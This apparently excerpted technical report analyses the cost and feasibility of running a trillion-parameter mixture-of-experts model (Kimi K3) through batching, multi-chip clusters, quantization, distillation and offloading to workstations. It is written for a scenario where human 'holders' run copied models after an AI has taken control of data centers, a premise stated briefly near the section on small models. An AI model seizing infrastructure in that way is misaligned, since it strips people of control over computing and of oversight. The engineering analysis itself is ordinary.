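Batching lets a chip use otherwise idle arithmetic units to generate tokens for other copies in the same pass. Each extra copy requires more arithmetic, but the chip doesn't have to read the weights again, so up to a point the additional tokens add almost no time.

That point is the critical batch size, where the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two terms of Erdil's formula equal for a model that uses all its weights gives

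critical batch = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and reads memory at about 3.35 TB/s. At one byte per parameter, the critical batch is about 300. It is the same in 16-bit arithmetic, because each parameter takes twice as many bytes and the chip computes half as fast. Running fewer than 300 copies leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, while running more makes every pass take longer without further reducing the cost per token.

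Mixture of experts raises this number. Each K3 token goes to 16 of 896 experts, so an expert receives on average one token in 56. For every expert to get 300 tokens, the batch has to contain 300 × 56, or about 17,000 tokens. The critical batch for the whole model is smaller, because the attention layers and shared experts work on every token. On a DGX B300, reading all of K3's weights takes 24 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for a batch of about 8,400 tokens takes the same time at peak speed.

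Very few groups of holders would have 8,400 tasks to run at once, so ten is a more realistic number. If the selector chose experts at random, a given token would have a 55 in 56 chance of not using a given expert. The chance that none of ten tokens used it would be (55/56)^10, or 83.5%. The ten tokens would therefore use 16.5% of the experts in each layer, or about 148, compared with 160 if no two tokens shared an expert. Ten people sharing one machine would therefore save only 8% of the expert reading that ten separate machines would do.

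But the 111 GB of other weights behave quite differently, because the chip reads them once for all ten copies.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts used per layer | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 10 | 148 | 350 GB | 35 GB |
| 100 | 748 | 1,320 GB | 13 GB |
| 1,000 | 896 | 1,560 GB | 1.6 GB |

Ten copies on the same machine would together generate almost four times as many tokens as one, compared with ten times as many for a model without experts. On server memory at 576 GB/s, total output would rise from 4.2 to about 16 tokens per second, although each copy would slow to 1.6. Compressing the 16-bit weights to 4 bits would make every copy faster but would also shrink the part that all copies share, and ten copies would then generate only about twice as many tokens as one.

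The assumption that experts are chosen at random is probably fair for unrelated tasks. Moonshot trained K3 with a method that pushes the selector to use all the experts about equally, according to a guide to K3 by SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers AI hardware. Copies that work on similar texts may well use more of the same experts than random choice would predict, in which case sharing would save more.

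The savings also depend on the software reading each expert only once per pass. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on two smaller models with batches of two to eight tokens. In all 70 measurements, a routine that removed duplicates read within 2.5% of the distinct experts' total size in bytes. A simpler routine that handled each token's experts separately read up to 2.35 times as much.

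### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators joined by fast links, although eight are enough to hold it. One reason is that eight leave too little memory for a large batch. A DGX B300 has 2.3 TB, of which about 0.74 TB is left after loading the weights. The fixed summaries alone would fill that at around 1,700 copies, far fewer than the batch of 8,400.

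The limit is much lower for long texts. Software that divides K3 among eight chips in the usual way stores a full copy of the growing cache on each chip, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 22 GB instead of 3 GB. SemiAnalysis found that a B300 server has room for 3.25 million tokens, enough for 32 such texts.

SemiAnalysis then tested the server with recordings of real programming sessions, in which the model typically read 142,000 tokens and wrote 444 at each turn. Total output rose with the number of simultaneous sessions, up to eight. With more than eight, the server kept deleting cached text that it soon needed again. It could have reused about 95% of what it had already read, but it reused less than 10%. LMSYS solved part of this problem by dividing the cache among the chips instead of copying it to each one, which raised the capacity of eight chips from 1.5 million to 12.2 million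 tokens. The same chips could then run 48 sessions and produce a total of 541 tokens per second.

Sixty-four B300s have 18.4 TB of memory. Even if each chip stored all the non-expert weights, about 10 TB would be left for caches, enough for 8,400 copies with about 27,000 tokens each. Each chip would hold only a sixty-fourth of the experts, but it would receive tokens for them from all the other chips, so every expert would have many tokens to process.

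The other reason is the traffic this creates. A token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Each expert requires about 3,584 numbers to be sent in each direction, or 11 KB if they take one byte on the way out and two on the way back. The expert then does 66 million FLOP of work on the token, which takes an H100 about 33 nanoseconds at its peak speed. At the link speeds Erdil gives for H100 servers, sending the 11 KB takes 24 nanoseconds between chips in one server and about 215 between servers. Within a server, the chips can send one group of tokens while they work on another, but over the slower network between servers they would spend most of their time waiting. Moonshot therefore recommends 64 chips in a single fast network, which eight ordinary servers joined by ordinary cables would not provide.

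In *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, a 2026 simulation study, communication took up an average of 89% of K3's running time across 192 arrangements of chips and networks. Many of these were arrangements that no sensible operator would choose. The fastest finished the simulated job in 0.23 seconds, and the slowest took 3.6 seconds. A group that connected its servers badly could lose most of what it had hoped to gain from them.

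### Measured output

Public measurements of K3 are hard to compare because speed depends heavily on the length of the input. Umans used a demanding test in which each task required reading 8,192 new tokens and writing 1,000. In that test, a single B300 server wrote a total of 552 tokens per second across 16 simultaneous tasks. It reached 907 at most, with each task running more slowly. Two servers with 16 older B200 chips between them were much slower, writing 80 tokens per second for one task and never much more than 400 in total.

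Umans used two B300 servers, one to read inputs and the other to write answers. The pair produced 1,163 tokens per second for 64 tasks, and each task still got at least 32 tokens per second. Output per chip was barely higher than on a single server with 16 tasks, but a long new input no longer delayed the answers to other tasks.

LMSYS reports the highest figure for K3, 2,633 tokens per second per chip, from a cluster of 32 chips in which half processed inputs and half generated answers. It calls this "total throughput", which seems to include input tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, as in vLLM's standard test, the output would be about 290 tokens per second per chip, or around 9,400 for the whole cluster.

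Smaller models and shorter texts allow much more. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) ran Kimi K2.5, which has a third of K3's active parameters, on eight B200s with 500 tasks at once, each with only 384 tokens to read. Total output ranged from 2,108 to 8,983 tokens per second, depending on how the software stored and processed the experts. Even the highest figure gives each task only 18 tokens per second, well below the 50 that feels smooth to someone waiting at a screen.

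### The cost of a million tokens

The table below converts these speeds into costs, assuming a B300 or GB300 rents for $6 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration. Featherless gives a median rent of $4.29 an hour for an H200, an older chip. All the costs in the table are proportional to the assumed rent.

| Use of the hardware | Output tokens per second | Per chip | Cost per million output tokens |
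|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 8 chips (vLLM) | 111 | 14 | $120 |
| One user with a draft model, 8 chips (vLLM) | 331 | 41 | $40 |
| 16 tasks, 8 chips (Umans) | 552 | 69 | $24 |
| Highest output, 8 chips (Umans) | 907 | 113 | $15 |
| Cluster of 32 chips (LMSYS, estimated) | 9,400 | 290 | $6 |

A lone user without a draft model pays about 20 times as much per token as the operator of a busy cluster. With a draft model, the lone user pays about seven times as much. Both figures assume that the lone user's server generates tokens around the clock. If it does so for only eight hours a day and sits idle the rest of the time, each token costs the user three times as much.

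Customer prices are consistent with these figures. SemiAnalysis found that at the end of July no provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, charged less than $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Umans's test had about 8.2 million input tokens for every million output tokens, so a customer would have paid about $40 for work that a single B300 server could do for $15 to $24.

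In long programming sessions, output accounts for only a small part of the cost. A typical turn has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million for input tokens that its servers have already read and saved. If 95% of the input is already saved, the turn costs about 7 cents, of which output accounts for less than one cent. If none were saved, the same turn would cost about 43 cents. For holders who use K3 as a programming agent, enough memory to save old text could be worth more than a faster chip.

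In this scenario, the holders would need to own their servers already rather than rent chips from a data center, and their running cost would be mostly electricity. A DGX B300 at its full 14.5 kW uses about 36 kWh to write a million tokens for one user, somewhat more than an average American home uses in a day. At 907 tokens per second, it uses about 4.4 kWh for the same number of tokens. The true figure for one user is probably lower, since a chip waiting for memory draws less than its maximum power.

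### What a lone user can still do

Batching makes tokens cheaper but slows each copy. A copy is fastest when it has the machine to itself, because every added copy means more experts and caches to read and more arithmetic to do. Operators of large clusters accept slower copies in order to run many more of them. At its most economical, LMSYS's cluster gave each user less than the 86 tokens per second that the same kind of hardware could reach when arranged for speed. A lone user of eight chips got 113 tokens per second.

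The minimum hardware is also the same for one user as for a thousand, because the weights take up 1.56 TB either way. Featherless estimates that two servers with eight H200s each, enough to hold K3 without noticeable loss, cost around $740,000. But a single user who buys them gets the same model as everyone else, at a speed that would satisfy a paying customer.

A group of sixteen would do better still. In Umans' test, a single B300 server generated about 38 tokens per second for each of 16 simultaneous tasks, even though every task began with thousands of tokens it had not processed before. For a sixteenth of the machine's price, each member would have a working copy of K3 that writes about ten times as fast as a person speaks.

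## Making the model smaller: quantization and distillation

Few holders would have a server with room for K3's 1.56 TB of weights. They could shrink the files through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Or they could use a different model that is small enough for one graphics card, and perhaps use K3 to help train it. Either choice saves a lot of memory but loses some ability, especially on long tasks.

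### Rounding a block of weights

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16 values. To lose as little precision as possible, quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale.

| Original weight | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
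| −0.13 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| −0.36 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| 0.58 | 6 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

The largest weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.70. This simple version of the method uses the integers from −7 to 7, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7, or 0.10. The software divides every weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and stores the integers along with the scale. To run the model, it multiplies each integer by the scale. The restored weights are off by 0.0225 on average, and none can be off by more than half the scale, or 0.05.

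Real blocks are longer, so the scale takes up less space per weight. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, describes a common 4-bit format in which 32 weights share one scale. A 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight. K3's format uses an 8-bit scale, so its experts average 4.25 bits per weight.

Two bits allow only four levels, which are −0.70, −0.23, 0.23 and 0.70 when spread evenly over the same range. The average error for this block rises about fivefold, to 0.116, and the weight of 0.01, which barely connected two units, becomes 0.23.

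A single large weight can also make the rest of its block less accurate. If the −0.70 were −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), a quantization method from the company Nari Labs, avoids this by first rotating each grid of weights, which reversibly mixes them to spread out large values.

Below 2 bits, rounding weights one at a time stops working well. The 1-bit format described in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running that family of models, instead uses a list of 2,048 patterns. Judging by the sizes in the guide, each pattern covers eight weights. For each group of eight, the software stores the 11-bit index of the closest pattern, which takes 1.375 bits per weight. Scale factors bring the total to 1.56 bits. Files labeled "1-bit" usually use somewhat more than one bit per weight.

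If the weights follow a bell curve, the mean squared error from quantizing them to R bits each is at least 2^(−2R) times their variance, or 0.4% of the variance at 4 bits, 6.3% at 2 bits and 25% at 1 bit. According to Kim, the best existing codes reach about 6.9% at 2 bits. Better number formats therefore can't help much more at 2 bits, and the remaining gains have to come from putting the errors where they do the least harm.

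### Calibration and uneven precision

An error in a weight matters only as far as it changes the model's output. A unit multiplies each weight by an incoming number, so an error of 0.03 shifts the result by 0.3 if the incoming number is usually around 10, but by only 0.003 if it is usually around 0.1. In a step called calibration, engineers run the original model on sample text and record what passes through each layer to find which weights get the large numbers. The software then rounds those weights more carefully.

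Quantization can also give more bits to sensitive parts of the model. Each added bit cuts the squared error to about a quarter. Suppose two equally large parts each have 3 bits per weight, and rounding does 10 units of damage in the first and 1 in the second, for a total of 11. Moving one bit per weight from the second part to the first changes the damage to 2.5 and 4, a total of 6.5, without changing the file size. Kim's software makes such trades across the whole model, within a total size limit. It keeps every main layer at 2 bits or more because its damage estimates failed at 1 bit.

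The choice of sample text has a large effect. Most of the text in a programming agent's session is files and program output that the model only reads. Kim counted errors only on the tokens that the model wrote. Kim found that tuning a 2-bit file on programming sessions alone reduced its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, to 77.3%, compared with 97.7% for the original. Adding general text raised the score to 86.0%. Holders who compress a model for one kind of work could damage its other abilities without noticing.

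Poor compression can ruin a model. Unsloth found that a slightly larger K3 file made by someone else was 21 times worse on perplexity (explained below) than Unsloth's smallest file. Unsloth credits its calibration and choice of layers, but a difference that large could also come from a bug.

### Why K3 already comes at four bits

Developers can prepare a model for rounding while they train it. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds the weights before each forward pass, measures the error of the rounded model, and applies the corrections to an unrounded copy of the weights. Over time, this produces weights that work well after rounding. Google trained versions of its Gemma 3 models this way, and Unsloth tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 67.07% at 4 bits, compared with 67.15% for the ordinary 16-bit model.

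Training for low precision is becoming normal for large open models. Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* describes a 284-billion-parameter model whose developer trained it for low precision and released its experts at 4.25 bits per weight. K3's experts come in the same format, presumably because its developer also trained it for low precision.

It also means that K3 can't be compressed as much further. Unsloth's smallest file of Qwen3.8-2.4T, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about 92% smaller than the original, 397 GB instead of 4.9 TB. Unsloth's smallest standard K3 file is only 62% smaller than the original. The gap is there because Alibaba published its model at 16 bits, while Moonshot had already done the first and safest part of the compression. If the holders copied a closed model, its files might be at 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight, and going down to 4 would probably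 reduce the model's quality only slightly.

### K3 below four bits

Unsloth made several smaller versions of K3 and compared each with the original. The bits per weight in this table are the file size divided by 2.8 trillion parameters.

| File size | Bits per weight | Same top token | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (lossless) | 4.5 | 100% | 0 | 1.46 |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.18 | 1.74 |
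| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 0.48 | 2.36 |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 0.56 | 2.58 |

The third column, top-1 agreement, is the share of positions in a text at which both versions assign the highest probability to the same next token. Both versions receive the same preceding text at each position, so an early disagreement doesn't affect later positions.

Top-1 agreement does not measure changes in confidence. If the original gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the compressed version gives them 60% and 40%, the top token is still the same. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities differ. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the original's probability for a token and q is the compressed version's. It is zero if the two versions give identical probabilities, and about 0.23 in this example.

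Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. That average is 69% for the original K3, 58% for the 861 GB file and 39% for the 594 GB file.

Unsloth has gone further by shortening the list of patterns from 2,048 to 256. It doesn't name the large model it tested, but the first row of its results matches the 594 GB version of K3. At 466 GB, the whole file would fit in the memory of the largest Mac Studio, but perplexity rises to 4.5 and agreement falls to 66%, so the model differs from the original on about one token in three.

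### How small disagreements add up

If each token had an independent 78.9% chance of matching the original model's, the chance of 32 matches in a row would be 0.789^32, or about 0.05%. With a 90.4% chance per token, it would be 4%. Real disagreements cluster in difficult passages, so the true figures are higher. In a test on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, Unsloth had the original and compressed versions generate 32 tokens from the same prompts. A heavily compressed version with 77% agreement on single tokens still matched the original after 32 tokens in about 8% of cases.

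A compressed model can write different text from the original without making a mistake, because there are many good ways to write a sentence or a program. Even the original K3 gives different answers when asked the same question twice. The danger is that some of the differences are errors the model can't recover from. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, an agent makes an average of about 150 tool calls per task (actions such as opening a file or running a program). If compression adds a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable error to each call, the agent still completes 86% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, but only 22% if the added chance is 1%.

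Agents catch many of their own mistakes, which can hide the damage done by quantization. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated customer service at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On telecom problems, Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7% of tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, and the model usually recovered in time. When the researchers recalculated the results with only two failures allowed, the 4-bit version scored 16.7 percentage points below the 16-bit version.

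The same study suggests that models that start out reliable usually stay so when quantized. Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and almost all of the new errors were of kinds the model already made at full precision. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6 models rarely invented tools at either 16 or 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits caused hardly any damage anywhere. The holders could therefore learn a lot by checking what mistakes the original model makes. They would also need to consider the consequences of a failed action, because a real server may not let an agent try ten times.

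Other tests at 4 bits had mixed results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that programming agents could keep their final accuracy while changing how they reached solutions and how they failed. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization lowered performance by only 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

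### Long tasks at one to three bits

The best evidence on compression below 4 bits comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which several groups have compressed. Kim ran the original and three NariQ files on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kim also collected Unsloth's published results for other files. Each percentage below compares a file with the original model in the same group's tests.

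| File | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NariQ | 3.0 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.5 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.0 | 75% | 84% |
| Unsloth | 3.8 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.0 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth | 2.5 | 54% | 75% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |

Short tests can understate how much compression harms a model. The 3-bit file from GSQ-RCO, another compression method, scored 96.9% on AIME, less than a point below the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original did.

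Kim's results suggest that most of this damage is avoidable. At 2.5 bits, the NariQ file solved 46 tasks and the original solved 44. Each had only one attempt per task and the difference is well within chance, so a real loss of around five points could have gone unnoticed. Kim also developed the method and used different agent software from Unsloth's, so part of the gap between the two groups' files may not be due to compression. At 2 bits, even the NariQ file lost a quarter of the tasks.

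Unsloth's advice on 1-bit files has been inconsistent. It called the 594 GB version of K3 "surprisingly usable" and recommended it as a good compromise between size and quality. In a later guide, written mainly about Qwen3.8-27B, it advised against using 1-bit files for tool calls because the models got stuck in loops, returned empty answers, or failed to call tools, although they could still answer short factual questions. The guide also used K3's 78.9% as an example of a number that is a poor guide to real use.

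In November 2026, however, Unsloth reported much better results from a new version of its method. A 1-bit file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8% on DeepSWE and 69.5% on Terminal Bench. According to the website Build Fast with AI, DeepSeek reported 74.2% and 90.6% for the uncompressed model at launch. The losses of 8 and 21 points are rough estimates, because the tests probably used different agent software and may have used different model versions. The compressed model can still use tools, since it solved most DeepSWE tasks.

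An individual uploader, vcruz305, makes the boldest claim for K3 itself in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, which offers a version of only 330 GB, or about 0.95 bits per weight. Its score fell from 85% to 79.5% on MMLU and from 96% to 92.5% on AIME, where the share of wrong answers nearly doubled. It matched the original's 94.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, but that test is easy for current models. Its tokens matched the original's 73.7% of the time. The uploader hasn't published the method or any results on long tasks.

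Compression can also change a model's individual answers without changing its overall score. Unsloth points to research on these "flips", in which some right answers become wrong and some wrong answers become right. A user who relied on one of the answers that became wrong would notice the change.

No one seems to have published DeepSWE results for K3's smaller files, so the holders would have to estimate the loss in ability from results for other models. Unsloth's 9 GB file of Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the original on 82.5% of tokens, which is more than the 594 GB version of K3 does. Newer Unsloth files of about the same size as the 9 GB one solved only half to three quarters as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. A careful 2.5-bit version of K3, at around 860 GB, would probably keep most of the model's ability on long tasks, but the 594 GB version may not be reliable for anything more complicated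 than answering questions.

### Heavily trained models lose more

The amount of training also seems to affect how much quantization harms a model. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of small language models and then quantized them. The damage grew with the number of training tokens and shrank with the number of parameters. Past a certain point, more training data made the quantized model worse. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on more text stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

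This could be a problem for the holders, because developers now train models on far more text than they used to. Kimi K2 had about 480 training tokens per active parameter but only 15 per total parameter, and each of its experts processed only about one token in 48. The experiments used small models with far less training data, and it isn't clear which of these ratios matters for a model like K3.

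If total parameters matter most, very large mixture-of-experts models should tolerate low precision better than small models that use every weight for every token. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on as much text as K2 would give it about 570 tokens per parameter. The 1-bit results fit this prediction, since the 27-billion-parameter model broke down and the DeepSeek model didn't. But the comparison is weak evidence because Unsloth had also improved its method by then.

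### A smaller model on one graphics card

Instead of compressing K3, the holders could run a model designed to be small. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with a top gaming card such as the RTX 5090 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

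Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, gives some idea of how much this matters, though it covers open models of any size. It measures how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The lag has been growing since January 2025.

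That analysis has its own problems. Researchers often test open models through outside companies, whose software may make the models look slightly worse than they are, and some of the "private" benchmarks aren't fully private. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which combines many benchmarks and covers models up to about October 2025, put open models' average lag at only 3 months. Still, if public tests understate the lag of single-card models by the same factor of nearly two, Epoch's 6 to 12 months would become roughly one to two years.

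Qwen3.8-27B is a recent example of a model that fits on one card. At 4 bits per weight it needs 17 to 19 GB of memory. The table compares it with its predecessor of the same size, with K3 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using scores from Unsloth's model guides.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.8 | 89.2 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.0 | 30.8 | 43.5 | 44.5 |
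| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE | 13.3 | 42.2 | 67.5 | 73.0 |

The Qwen and K3 figures come from different test setups, so small differences between them mean little. The gap is only about four points on science questions but much larger on obscure knowledge and long programming tasks. A small model can store fewer facts, and long tasks expose weaknesses that a multiple-choice test doesn't. But Qwen3.8-27B scored three times as high as its predecessor on DeepSWE without needing more memory.

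On some agent tasks, Qwen3.8-27B does about as well as much larger models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about a cyberattack, searches logs for traces of it, and writes a rule to detect it. With enough turns to finish, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for K3, 0.69 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.68 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 50 tasks, differences this small don't show which model is best. A group that needed this kind of work done would have little reason to buy a server for K3.

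Careful compression lets more people run the small model. Kim's 2.5-bit version takes up 8.4 GB and the 3-bit version 10.1 GB, so either would fit on many ordinary gaming cards. The KV cache also needs memory, and Kim notes that fitting long texts on a 16 GB card will take further work.

### The falling cost of a given ability

Small models improve because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rate of this improvement using the prices of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

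Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can sell access to, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement, from better models and software, was about threefold per year. The rate varied widely, with prices falling by a factor of 31 per year among models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of 1.7 among those with the lowest.

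Qwen3.8-27B uses about a quarter as many parameters per token as K3. If the price of a given level of performance falls threefold per year, a model that much cheaper to run should match K3 after about 15 months. However, Qwen3.8-27B also needs around 90 times less memory than K3, and the price estimates don't measure how fast memory requirements fall.

DeepSeek's models improved faster than that. V4-Flash, released at the end of July 2026, outperformed the three-month-old preview of the larger V4-Pro, according to Unsloth. The lossless version of V4-Flash takes up 162 GB, about a tenth as much as K3. It fits on a good workstation but not on a single gaming card.

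### Distillation

Distillation passes some of a large model's ability to a small one. The large model, the teacher, writes answers to many questions, and the developer trains the small model, the student, on those answers. In the stricter version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, which gives it more information than the chosen words alone. The holders of a copied model could get all of these probabilities because they have the weights, while people who can use a closed model only through its developer's service usually can't. But the teacher and student may divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities harder to compare.

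Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a given ability several-fold. Its clearest example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into smaller Qwen models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while the distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%, respectively. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% and the same distilled models scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

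Epoch expects much larger savings for narrow abilities than for broad ones. Its author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad range of abilities. A hundredth of K3 is 28 billion parameters, about what fits on one graphics card. The holders therefore shouldn't expect to get K3 onto a gaming PC this way, although they might get one or two of its skills there.

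Distillation requires modest hardware if the student model already exists. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 requires about 4 billion tokens of text. Generating that much text with K3 would take 51 days at 907 tokens per second, the highest output that Umans measured for K3 on a single B300 server. Training Qwen3.8-27B on K3's answers takes 6 × 27 billion × 4 billion, or 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which the same server could do in about a day at a tenth of its peak speed. The training needs about 380 GB of memory at 14 bytes per parameter, well within what the server has.

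Larger projects are impractical on one server. Epoch mentions that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and K3 would need three and a half years to generate that many. Training a new 27-billion-parameter student from scratch, on as many tokens as K2 was trained on, would take about 11 years.

Distillation doesn't replace all other training. Epoch notes that models usually learn to reason in many settings through large-scale trial and error, and that distilled models may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other tasks.

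### Whether small models would keep improving

Nearly all the small models in Epoch's data came from companies with large data centers, such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of these models learned directly from larger ones. In this scenario the AI controls the data centers, so those companies could no longer produce new small models. The holders therefore could not count on the trend in Epoch's figure continuing, with a single graphics card always able to run the best model of a year before.

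A group led by universities made s1-32B, one of the models in Epoch's data, by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on a small set of worked examples. The new model scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5 32B. A small group with a few good servers could plausibly repeat that improvement, but only by starting from a model that someone else had already pre-trained, as Alibaba had here.

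The holders would therefore be left with the best small models that existed when they lost the data centers. A year later those models would be a year further behind, and the AI could keep training better ones. The threefold yearly improvement would not continue by itself, because much of it comes from new training runs and the experiments that precede them.

Compression could keep improving because it needs far less hardware than training. *NariQ* has a single author at a small company, and Unsloth got its November results by applying a better method to finished models. Calibrating smaller versions of K3 requires running the full 1.56 TB model, as Unsloth did, but one group with one large server could do that and share the smaller files.

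## Running trillion-parameter models on home and workstation hardware

The holders could still run K3 without a server that has room for its 1.56 TB of weights. They would use offloading, which means keeping part of the model in ordinary memory or on disk when it doesn't all fit on the graphics card. People have done this on machines as small as a laptop. Their speeds range from one word every few seconds to about three words per second, and smaller trillion-parameter models run faster.

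### How offloading works

A mixture-of-experts model can be split between fast and slower memory. Every token uses the attention layers and the shared experts, so these go in the graphics card's memory, which is the fastest available. Each of the other experts is idle most of the time, and together they are far too big for the card, so they go in the machine's ordinary memory, or on its disk if that memory is also too small. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) explains that this split lets a single machine with little graphics memory run a trillion-parameter model.

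To write a token, the machine works through the layers in order. In each layer, the graphics card does the attention step and the selector picks the experts. The card then sends a few thousand numbers to the processor, the computer's main chip. The processor reads the chosen experts, does their arithmetic and sends back the result, and the next layer can begin. The card and the processor mostly take turns, so the shortest possible time per token is roughly the sum of two reading times:

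time per token = always-used weights ÷ card bandwidth + chosen experts ÷ bandwidth of wherever they are

One K3 token uses 26 GB of experts. The time to read them depends enormously on where they are:

| Location of the experts | Speed | Time to read 26 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of an RTX 5090 | 1.8 TB/s | 0.014 s |
| Ordinary memory, server with two processors | 1.2 TB/s | 0.02 s |
| Ordinary memory, server with one processor | 0.58 TB/s | 0.045 s |
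| Internal SSD of a 2026 MacBook Pro | 12.8 GB/s | 2 s |
| SSD in a USB enclosure | 0.94 GB/s | 28 s |

The slowest link limits the speed even if only a small part of the model depends on it. Moving a tenth of the experts from the one-processor server's memory to the MacBook's SSD would add 0.2 seconds per token, five times as long as it takes to read the other nine tenths from memory.

K3's always-used weights take up 111 GB at 16 bits, but the largest consumer card has 32 GB. At about 4 bits, the weights shrink to 27 GB, which just fits. They can't shrink much further. In *The WASTE inference engine*, Bambini reports that text quality collapsed at 3 bits because Moonshot had trained only the experts to tolerate low precision.

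### Computing the experts on the processor

Running the chosen experts on the processor is faster than copying them to the graphics card for each token. Copies would have to cross PCIe, the card's connection to the rest of the computer, which carries about 64 GB/s in its fifth version. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, uses 20.4 GB of experts per token at 8 bits per parameter. Copying them over PCIe would take about 0.32 seconds, while a server with two processors can read them from its own memory in 0.017 seconds. The graphics card is much better at arithmetic, but writing one token requires so little that the processor can keep up.

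The free program KTransformers made this approach popular. KTransformers' *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025) describes running DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits with 14 GB of graphics memory and 382 GB of ordinary memory.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) improved considerably on KTransformers in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*. They calculated that it used only about half the memory bandwidth of its developers' test machine. Their program divides each expert's work more finely among the processor's cores, so the cores spend less time waiting for one another. It also has a fast routine for 8-bit weights, which server processors can't multiply directly.

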